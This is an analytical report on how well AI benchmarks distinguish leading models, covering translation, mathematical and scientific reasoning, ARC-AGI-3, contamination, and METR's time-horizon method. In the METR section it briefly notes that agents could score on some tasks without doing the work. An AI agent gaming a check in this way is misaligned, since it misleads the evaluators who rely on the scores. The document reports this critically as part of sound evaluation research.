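With six models and no ties, Spearman's formula becomes ρ = 1 − Σd²/35. A correlation of 0.94 requires Σd² = 2, which means that the round trips and the voters ranked the models in the same order except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Only six of the 720 possible orders are at least that close to a given order, so chance would produce such a match about once in 120 tries. The agreement is probably real, though six models are too few to tell how strong it would be among many.

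The low correlations are much less informative. With only six models, two unrelated sets of scores typically give a ρ within about 0.45 of zero, so neither −0.09 nor −0.26 is evidence of a negative relationship. The six models are also three pairs of close relatives, so they provide fewer than six independent cases. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and offer the correlations only as a contrast to read alongside the error analysis. A wider range of models would give more precise figures, but it would also bring back a problem for factor analysis, which is that stronger models tend to do better at everything.

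LMArena has drawn serious criticism as a measure of AI models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model on the site and withdraw the scores they did not want. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, chance would put the highest-rated one about two standard errors above its true level. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, and the paper estimates that extra data could improve results on a test drawn from the site by up to 112%. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing a few votes can change the top of the rankings, and cites work showing that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could change it too. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure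 how persuasive typical users find replies to typical questions.

Unequal access to data matters less in a comparison of six open models than in one between Google and a small laboratory. Unstable rankings among closely matched models matter more, because the study deliberately included models of similar standing. If voters reward persuasive replies, the correlation of 0.94 connects round-trip scores to something broader than fluency. The votes are also not a fully independent check on the automatic judge. The researchers chose Grok 4.1 Fast partly because it ranked highly on LMArena, then cited the agreement with LMArena as evidence that it judged well. However, two other scoring methods and other judges gave nearly the same order of models.

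The researchers also separately tested round trips on 60 texts full of idioms, ambiguous words and sudden changes of tone, sending each through eight sequences of languages. Models that did well on the main benchmark did well here too, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. When an intermediate translation was awkward, stronger models often carried the awkwardness back into English, where the judge could see it. This answers part of the old objection to round trips, although a translation that is too formal for its reader could still come back as acceptable English.

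### Major languages

On ordinary text in major languages, the strongest systems have scored close to the maximum for some time. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that human markers at the 2024 WMT contest almost always gave the best system for each language between 90 and 100 points out of 100. In response, the organisers chose harder source texts for the next contest, which compared 60 systems, with people judging half of the 30 language pairs (Steingrímsson, Yankovskaya and Zouhar, 2025). Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) describes WMT24++, an expanded version of the 2024 test, as mostly "solved" by the top systems and much easier than the 2026 test.

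Even on the 2026 texts, a small model can match the leaders. In *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Lumen, a 14-billion-parameter model at Alibaba, to translate in 23 language directions. An automatic judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored each system from 1 to 5 for quality and for how well it followed instructions, such as keeping to a formal tone. Lumen averaged 4.60, against 4.63 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 4.59 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same judge had supplied the reward during Lumen's training, so Lumen may be unusually good at scoring well with it. But a different automatic scoring system, in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), also placed Lumen and GPT-5.5 near the top.

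Both results come from automatic judges. The contest's page, *EMNLP 2026*, announced a plan for people to evaluate the submitted systems side by side, but Wang and colleagues submitted Lumen before those results were available. Fluency still separates some models. The FACET ranking put three small general-purpose models near the bottom, including OpenAI's open GPT OSS 20B, which is larger than Lumen. A developer can evidently make a small model excellent at translation by training it for that task, and this skill is little evidence of the model's other abilities.

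Differences between strong models reappear on harder texts. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages that most current systems mistranslate. Contributors wrote each source text, a correct translation and rules for checking it. They could submit an example only if at least eight of the ten systems on the project's website broke a rule. One English example reads "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google Translate all put it into Czech with the usual word for a female nurse, although the sentence shows that both are men.

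A checker model receives the rules and decides whether a translation obeys them. The figures below come from Google's open model Gemma 4, run on a selection of 911 text examples both as a checker with the rules and as an ordinary judge without them.

| Translator | Passes every rule | Score from the ordinary judge (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | 99.1% | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 83.3 |
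| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 87.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.9% | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.7% | 80.4 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.9 |

The ordinary judge gave all four language models similar scores, all higher than the score for the correct human translation. A judge that would make the same mistake as the translator is unlikely to notice it. When the judge used the rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed more than twice as often as Kimi K3, an open Chinese model. The selection of examples probably did not create this gap, because the contributors chose texts that most systems failed, and the systems they saw included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol but not Kimi K3.

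On a sample of 317 examples, human markers who did not see the rules gave the human translation 81, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus 64 and Google Translate 39. People could therefore tell the leading model from a weaker one on these texts. But contributors chose the texts to be hard, and the researchers warn that the results do not describe a typical user's experience.

A further experiment suggests why the systems fail. The tested language models passed 7.2% of examples on average without help, 89.8% when the prompt included the human-written rules, and 12.9% when the models first had to write their own rules. They could usually write an acceptable sentence once they had a description of the trap, but could seldom identify the trap themselves. Some rules nearly give the answer away, so the 89.8% overstates how well a model would do with a general hint. Still, producing the Czech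 for "male nurse" is a matter of form, whereas concluding from "men's world record" that the nurses are men takes reasoning. In major languages, the remaining gap between strong models seems to come largely from differences in functional competence.

This supports premise 2 for everyday text in major languages, with one reservation. If round trips and users rank six similar models in nearly the same order, those models still differ consistently when they write French or Korean. The differences are too small for ordinary benchmarks to measure reliably, and a small model with specialised training can close the gap.

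### Low-resource languages

The gap is much larger in low-resource languages. Skorobogat and colleagues measured it with a longer round trip, in which a model translated each of 200 English texts through four languages in turn and then back into English. One chain ran through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and another through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The table gives the percentage of texts that still scored at least 80. The figures for major languages average three chains through Europe, the Near East and East Asia.

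| Model | Major languages | African chain | South American chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97.0 | 78.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.0 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) | 89.5 | 41.0 | 15.0 |
| GLM-5 (thinking) | 89.8 | 30.5 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K2 (thinking) | 84.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Average MQM scores fell just as sharply. The best open models scored above 88 in the major languages and below 50 in the two low-resource chains. Gemini-3-Flash, the only closed model in the study, fell from 91 to 75.

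A chain of translations makes each step look worse than it is. If each of the five steps independently preserved the meaning 90% of the time, only 59% of texts would survive all five, which is also Gemini-3-Flash's average for the two low-resource chains. The result also cannot show which language caused the loss of meaning, though Portuguese and Spanish are unlikely to be the main problem in the South American chain. The evidence that round trips agree with users covers only Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, and nobody has shown that speakers of Hausa or Guarani would rank the models in this order. Still, a drop from 84% to 0.5% is too large for these doubts to explain.

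Thinking helped somewhat in these languages. It raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's average pass rate on the two low-resource chains from 1.0% to 7.2% but slightly lowered Gemma-4-31B's. The paper concludes that thinking hurts the translation of slang and other informal text, but its figures are mixed. Across all eight chains, thinking lowered DeepSeek's pass rate on informal passages from 36.6% to 27.8% and raised GLM-5's from 33.1% to 45.9%.

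Specialised training has limits here too. Lumen's developers increased the share of low-resource languages in its training text and added synthetic examples, but 98% of its translations from English into German scored at least 4 out of 5 for quality, compared with 77% into Ligurian, a regional language of Italy, and 72% into Northern Sami. These scores may be too high, because an automatic judge that knows little Sami will miss errors in it.

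Premise 2 is therefore false as a general statement, since models still differ widely in their fluency in Amharic or Quechua. That difference does not show that such fluency marks the frontier. On the African chain, Gemma-4-31B passed 60% of texts, while Qwen3.5-397B, with almost 13 times as many parameters, passed 41%. The two best models both come from Google, and one is small enough to suggest that the choice of training data matters more here than general capability. The study tested no Anthropic models and only one from OpenAI, the open GPT-OSS-120B, which passed 1.5% of texts on the African chain and 1.0% on the South American one. It therefore cannot show whether the leading laboratories' best models differ in these languages. Whether weak fluency also holds back agents that work in them is a separate question.

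## Multi-step reasoning in mathematics and science

Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through a chain of steps that each depend on earlier ones. A right answer does not prove that a model reasoned. For example, 100!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, ends in 24 zeros. Many puzzle books print this answer, so a model may have learned it from its training text. A model can also work it out. Each zero at the end needs a factor of 10, which is 2 times 5, and the product has more than enough 2s, so only the 5s need counting. Twenty of the numbers are multiples of 5, and four of those (25, 50, 75 and 100) contain a second factor of 5, which gives 24.

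A fluent explanation can lead to a wrong answer. For example, a model might clearly and confidently explain that 100! ends in exactly twenty zeros because each of the twenty multiples of five up to 100 supplies one zero, but this is wrong. To separate reasoning from recall, a test maker can ask about 130! instead. The answer is 26 + 5 + 1 = 32, which few texts print, so a model that only remembers the answer for 100! will get it wrong.

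Published tests often mix multi-step reasoning with other abilities. For a study of reasoning in physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) started from 144 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The researchers read each one and removed those that needed no multi-step reasoning, such as questions about the exponents in a little-known theory. This left 99 questions, so almost a third of the original set did not test multi-step reasoning.

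### Why written steps raise scores

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer at once, all the work must fit into the first few tokens. Writing out intermediate steps adds computation, and the model can use the text of each finished step to produce the next. Longer answers also leave room for checking. If a model gets each step of a 20-step solution right 95% of the time, it will complete the whole solution without a mistake only 36% of the time. If it rereads its work and repairs half of its mistakes, that figure rises to 60%.

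Researchers first obtained this effect in 2022 by changing the prompt. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, describes how the technique began as outside software around GPT-3, moved inside OpenAI, and reached the public as the reasoning model o1. The paper also says that, as of March 2026, the latest models without such reasoning still did poorly on the foundation's first set of puzzles, from 2019, despite more pretraining.

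Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) combined several mathematics tests into one index to measure the size of the change in mathematics. Two straight lines fit the results best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, as they also did on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The written steps may not explain all of the gain, because developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer in the same months. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a machine-learning test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, though it had little data from before reasoning models. The gains it found were in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, so they may not extend to other kinds of reasoning.

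### Mathematics tests

Some mathematics competitions grade only final answers, while others grade proofs. Every answer on the American exam that DeepSeek used to test R1-Zero is a whole number from 0 to 999, which a program checks against the key. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants write proofs for six problems, and human markers give each up to seven points. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) points out that the OpenAI and Google entries that tied at the 2025 Olympiad came from general-purpose models. Their equal scores do not show which model is better, and the tables that OpenAI published with its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 contain no competition mathematics.

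FrontierMath is a set of problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and kept mostly unpublished. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, so a program can mark it. Tier 4, the hardest part, is intended to be at research level. The table gives scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* on Tier 4 and three science tests.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | Terminal-Bench Science |
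|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 96.0% | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 93.7% | 65.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 92.6% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 94.6% | not given | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 93.7% | 63.6% | 30.0% |

Most of the Tier 4 percentages fit a set of 41 problems, on which 97.6% would mean 40 solved and 87.8% would mean 36. OpenAI calls the test saturated. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues is about 0.18 for the five models, which does not count as saturated, but the index depends on the gap between first and fifth place. Tier 4 still shows that Opus 5 is behind Astra, but Astra has almost no room left for improvement, so the test can no longer show that a newer model is better.

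Test makers have started using problems whose answers nobody knows. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites two such collections, Epoch AI's set of open problems and HorizonMath, which checks proposed answers automatically.

### Science questions and research tasks

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Random guessing would score about 25%. Six models from three companies scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. The best model leads the fifth-best by 2.3 percentage points, or fewer than five questions, and the saturation index is 0.93. GPQA Diamond is therefore no longer useful for determining which of these models is strongest.

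The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam with a large group of contributors because tests such as MMLU had become too easy, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes 2,700 questions across dozens of subjects, of which 24% are multiple-choice and 13% require reading a diagram or figure. All have short, definite answers, so they can be marked automatically. The best score rose from 13.4% at release to 44.7% by April 2026, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 has since reached 65.0%, though some of that rise may come from its use of tools.

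GPT-6 Astra came first on the other three tests in the table but scored 6 to 8 points below all three Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam. The exam is meant to test both depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge, and Astra may be weaker in knowledge or in using tools to find information. A regulator who used only this exam would pick a different leading model from one who used FrontierMath.

Some benchmarks test whether a model can carry out research tasks. In Terminal-Bench Science, an agent works on scientific problems from a computer's command line. Claude Fable 5.1 solved more than twice as many of these problems as Fable 5, although the two tied on FrontierMath Tier 4. Other research benchmarks separate models less clearly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% on LifeSciBench and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a genetics test, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.9% and 32.3%. These scores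 leave plenty of room for better models. But a low score on a research task can come from poor use of software as well as from poor reasoning, as it can on programming benchmarks.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 relies as little as possible on language and school knowledge. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell, sees the new grid, and acts again. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The makers tried every game on ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two of them finished on first sight.

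The score measures how few actions a player needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a limit on the credit for using fewer actions than people. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A model that finishes all five levels in twice as many actions as people gets 25%. A model that matches people on the first two levels and then gets stuck gets 3/15, or 20%.

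When the test came out in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard setup.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | not given |
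| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100.0% |

The two setups differ in what they let the model remember. The standard setup lets the model pass notes to itself from one turn to the next but discards the rest of its reasoning after every action. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the hidden reasoning and summarises long games when they no longer fit in the context window. The dispute began in the summer, when OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with these two features and announced that it had beaten Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that a fair comparison requires the same setup for everyone, without company-specific settings.

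The choice of setup mattered more than the amount of reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard setup with reasoning at the maximum. More reasoning usually raised the score in the standard setup, from 17.5% at "low" to 62.7% at the maximum, although "none" did better than "low". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* used the gap between the setups to criticise OpenAI for promoting the 99.9% figure.

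Even so, the scaffold cannot explain most of the progress since March. Scores rose from 0.5% to 70.3% on the standard setup alone, which ARC Prize designed to give every company's model the same minimal interface. The standard score still depends on more than the model, because a model needs software that controls what it remembers to play a game of many turns, and discarding its reasoning after each move is also a design choice. The standard score is fairer for ranking companies, while the adapted score is closer to what a customer can get from the model.

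Some scaffolds go beyond managing memory and are written for particular games. ARC Prize hired researchers to write software for three of the public games, then tested it on the others. With one such scaffold, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize therefore keeps game-specific software off its official leaderboard. OpenAI says its settings do not target ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize now publishes both figures.

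In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. It calls the result a step change but not proof of general intelligence, because every game has fixed rules and a definite goal.

### Results on open problems

A benchmark needs questions whose answers are known or easy to check. Research mathematics offers another kind of evidence. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He found grids with about n^(1 + c/log log n) such pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same is true of the largest number of pairs any arrangement can have.

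In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The construction used class field towers, which come from a part of number theory developed for quite different purposes. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a simpler version on the same day. According to *Automation Without Understanding*, one of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's most prestigious journal. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Noga Alon calls the result an outstanding achievement and recalls that Erdős often raised the problem in lectures. The exact growth rate is still unknown, and the best known upper limit is about n^(4/3).

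Nobody could have leaked the answer to this question, because nobody had found it yet. Most experts believed the conjecture was true, so a model that had only absorbed the literature would have been more likely to support it than to refute it.

The scaffold around a model also deserves some of the credit. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes one in which many agents work on a problem in rounds and pass on partial results, objections and failed attempts. After OpenAI's announcement, the scaffold's developers tried it on the unit distance problem, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds it had produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro was already available in March, when it scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, so it had probably not seen the solution in training. But the scaffold's developers already knew that the conjecture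 was false and that an AI model could show it, which is a large hint about where to look. The experiment suggests that a good scaffold can get research-level mathematics out of a model that scored far below the later leaders on other tests.

OpenAI published ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science on 1 August. Two results on prime numbers came with GPT-6 Astra in September. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced the figure to 240. Astra helped reduce it to 186. It also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps that had stood for more than 80 years. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) also lists Levent Alpöge's formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, one of the central problems of number theory, among recent advances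 by language models. The formalisation is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof.

These successes show what the best systems can do, but they are hard to use as markers. A list of ten solved problems gives no success rate without the number attempted. As with the cyber range, only one model can be the first to solve a problem, and later models may have had access to the solution. Human involvement also varies, from choosing the problem to steering the work. The successes are most useful as a check on benchmarks. A 98% score on FrontierMath would look doubtful if models had never proved anything new, but they now have.

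### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

Contamination occurs when test questions or close copies of them appear in a model's training data, so that its score reflects memory as well as reasoning. Scale AI keeps a private set of questions for Humanity's Last Exam, and a much higher score on the public questions suggests contamination. OpenAI ran a similar check with ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original version and 39.0% on a new version with flaws from the previous three months, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so these drops are upper estimates of the effect of contamination.

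A test can be contaminated even if its private questions never leak. In the older puzzle tests ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the private questions resemble the public ones. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that worked. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave grids of plain numbers and mentioned neither the test nor its colours, yet the model wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the test's colour code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published only 25 of the 135 games and made the private ones deliberately different. This makes training on the public games less useful, but a company could still train on invented games in the same style, and outsiders cannot inspect its training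 data.

Errors in the answer key also distort scores. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found that 16 of the 99 physics questions had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. A model that reasoned perfectly about those questions would score lower than one that had memorised the key. According to Lee, errors in about 6.5% of MMLU questions limit the highest honest score to about 93%. The limit for Humanity's Last Exam is unknown, but if the other subjects were as faulty as physics, it would be about 84%, less than 20 points above the current best score.

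### Best performance and reliable performance

Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on one try, but someone who hands work to a model may care more about whether it succeeds every time. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tests this on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The researchers started from questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. They grouped the prompts into families of four close variants.

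The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one try. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Repetition alone accounts for part of that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will give four right answers in a row 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. Consistency also separated the models far better than peak performance did. Among 12 representative models, all scored between 98.5% and 100% when allowed several tries, but their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% when they had to be consistent.

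The exam's results reflect perception more than reasoning. Visual tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on them than on text tasks. The same weakness appears in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which tested models in July on tasks such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, then one of the strongest models at reasoning and programming, scored 3.5%. Newer models may do better, but these results show that a model can score high on reasoning and still fail at tasks people find easy.

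Because Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that had caused earlier models to make mistakes, 85.8% underestimates reliability on ordinary questions. Reliability may fall below 85.8% on harder work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports, from OpenAI's figures, that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test that requires finding and combining figures from real spreadsheets and reports. Its average on a single attempt must therefore lie between 62.5%, if it always fails the same questions, and about 91%, if it is equally likely to fail any of them.

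### How long a reasoning score stays useful

Premise 3 is that scores on multi-step reasoning separate the leading models from the rest. At the end of 2026, some of these scores clearly do. ARC Prize's *Results* lists six entries above 96% on ARC-AGI-3, all from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8% in October. On the older ARC-AGI-1, the same model scored 94.5%, close to the leaders' 98.5%. Differences in setup may explain some of the ARC-AGI-3 gap, since Astra scored 30 to 40 points higher when it could remember its reasoning, but they are unlikely to explain all 90 points.

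The premise is weaker for ranking the leading models. Less than four points separate first and sixth place on that list, and a model's position can depend on the test, as Astra's results on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam show. The premise also needs a date, because ARC-AGI-3 went from too hard for every model to too easy for the best ones in eight months. In the first month it could not separate models, because they all scored close to zero. A law that named a particular reasoning test would have to replace it about once a year. Test makers can keep up by using open problems and longer tasks, or by measuring consistency, which still separates models that get top scores on a single try.

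## Programming and tasks that take people hours or days

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad get four and a half hours for three problems, but much skilled work takes longer and changes along the way. A programmer who fixes one bug in a large system often finds another that makes sense only in light of the first fix. METR measures how well AI agents handle such work by timing human experts on a set of tasks and then checking which of those tasks an agent can complete. It uses the results to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%.

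How long a task is depends partly on whether people can divide up the work. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems. A thousand people could take one each and finish within the hour, so METR counts the set as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. The same goes for finding a few phrases in ten million words, since searchers can split up the text.

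Mistakes in a long task also add up, as they do in a long written solution, and lower the odds of success unless the agent notices and repairs them. Failing one of a thousand separate problems does not affect the others.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. The set used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks: 66 short ones that METR wrote for the purpose, 157 from the HCAST collection, and five machine-learning projects from RE-Bench. Nearly all involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of the harder tasks from the original set, in which the agent has to write software that matches payments arriving out of order from different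 time zones and in different currencies. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

METR first pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to complete each task as quickly as they can with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one slow attempt. For example, successes of one hour and four hours give √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 2.5. METR lacks usable times for 29% of the tasks and substitutes an expert's estimate, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians.

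Next, METR runs the agent on each task six times and records each run as a success or a failure. The agent's speed does not affect the result. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for less than an hour.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success is

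p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

An algorithm picks the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives each task in a large family of similar tasks less weight, so one kind of problem does not dominate. Rearranging the formula gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t), which is a straight line of steepness β when plotted against the logarithm of human time. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β, so h is the 50% time horizon.

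Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and succeeds on 80% of 30-minute tasks. At 30 minutes, t/h is 1/4, and p is 0.8 only if (1/4)^β = 1/4. So β is 1 and the curve is p = 1/(1 + t/2), with t in hours. This gives success rates of 67% at one hour, 33% at four hours and 20% at eight. Doubling a task's length doubles the odds against success, which are 1:1 at two hours, 2:1 at four and 4:1 at eight.

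A 50% chance can also hide large differences between tasks. METR looked at an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. On the rest, the outcome varied from run to run.

### The trend and the January 2026 revision

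Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. According to Lee, GPT-3.5 could manage tasks of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 about 4 minutes and o1 about 40 minutes. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours.

In January 2026, METR expanded its original set of 170 tasks to the current 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or agents could score without doing the work. It also changed the software that runs the tests. The table shows how these changes affected the 50% horizons, in minutes.

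| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Uncertainty range (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which means the horizon grows 6.9-fold in a year instead of 4.6-fold. The models had not changed, and METR thinks the estimates probably shifted because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new software made less difference, although GPT-4o and o3 did measurably better with the old software.

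The speed of the trend has held up well under reanalysis. METR treats each human time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The analysis could not check whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones, and the doubling time could change.

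It is much less certain whether growth is speeding up. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four types of curve to the data, and all four fitted equally well but gave different forecasts. Under steady exponential growth, models would reach tasks that take a person 125 years sometime between mid-2031 and late 2033, while under one of the accelerating curves they would do so between mid-2028 and early 2032.

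### Too few long tasks

To locate the point where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR timed people on five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks, so the data put only a loose upper limit on its horizon. Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. The estimate for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, was about half as long, which is inside that range.

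When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Earlier measurements had a milder form of this problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the test then had only 14 tasks.

With so few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on details of the calculation. In a METR (2026) note, Alexander Barry changed Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can account for those failures only by becoming flatter, which makes it reach 50% at a longer task length. With the failures removed, the curve became steeper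 and reached 50% at a shorter length.

The choice of tasks matters even more. About 15% of them are public, including all five from RE-Bench. When Barry used only the private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks, one of which Opus 4.6 always completed and Opus 4.5 always failed. Training on the public tasks could produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Barry notes that Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks in which the agent has to make a program faster or better. He suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can change the result.

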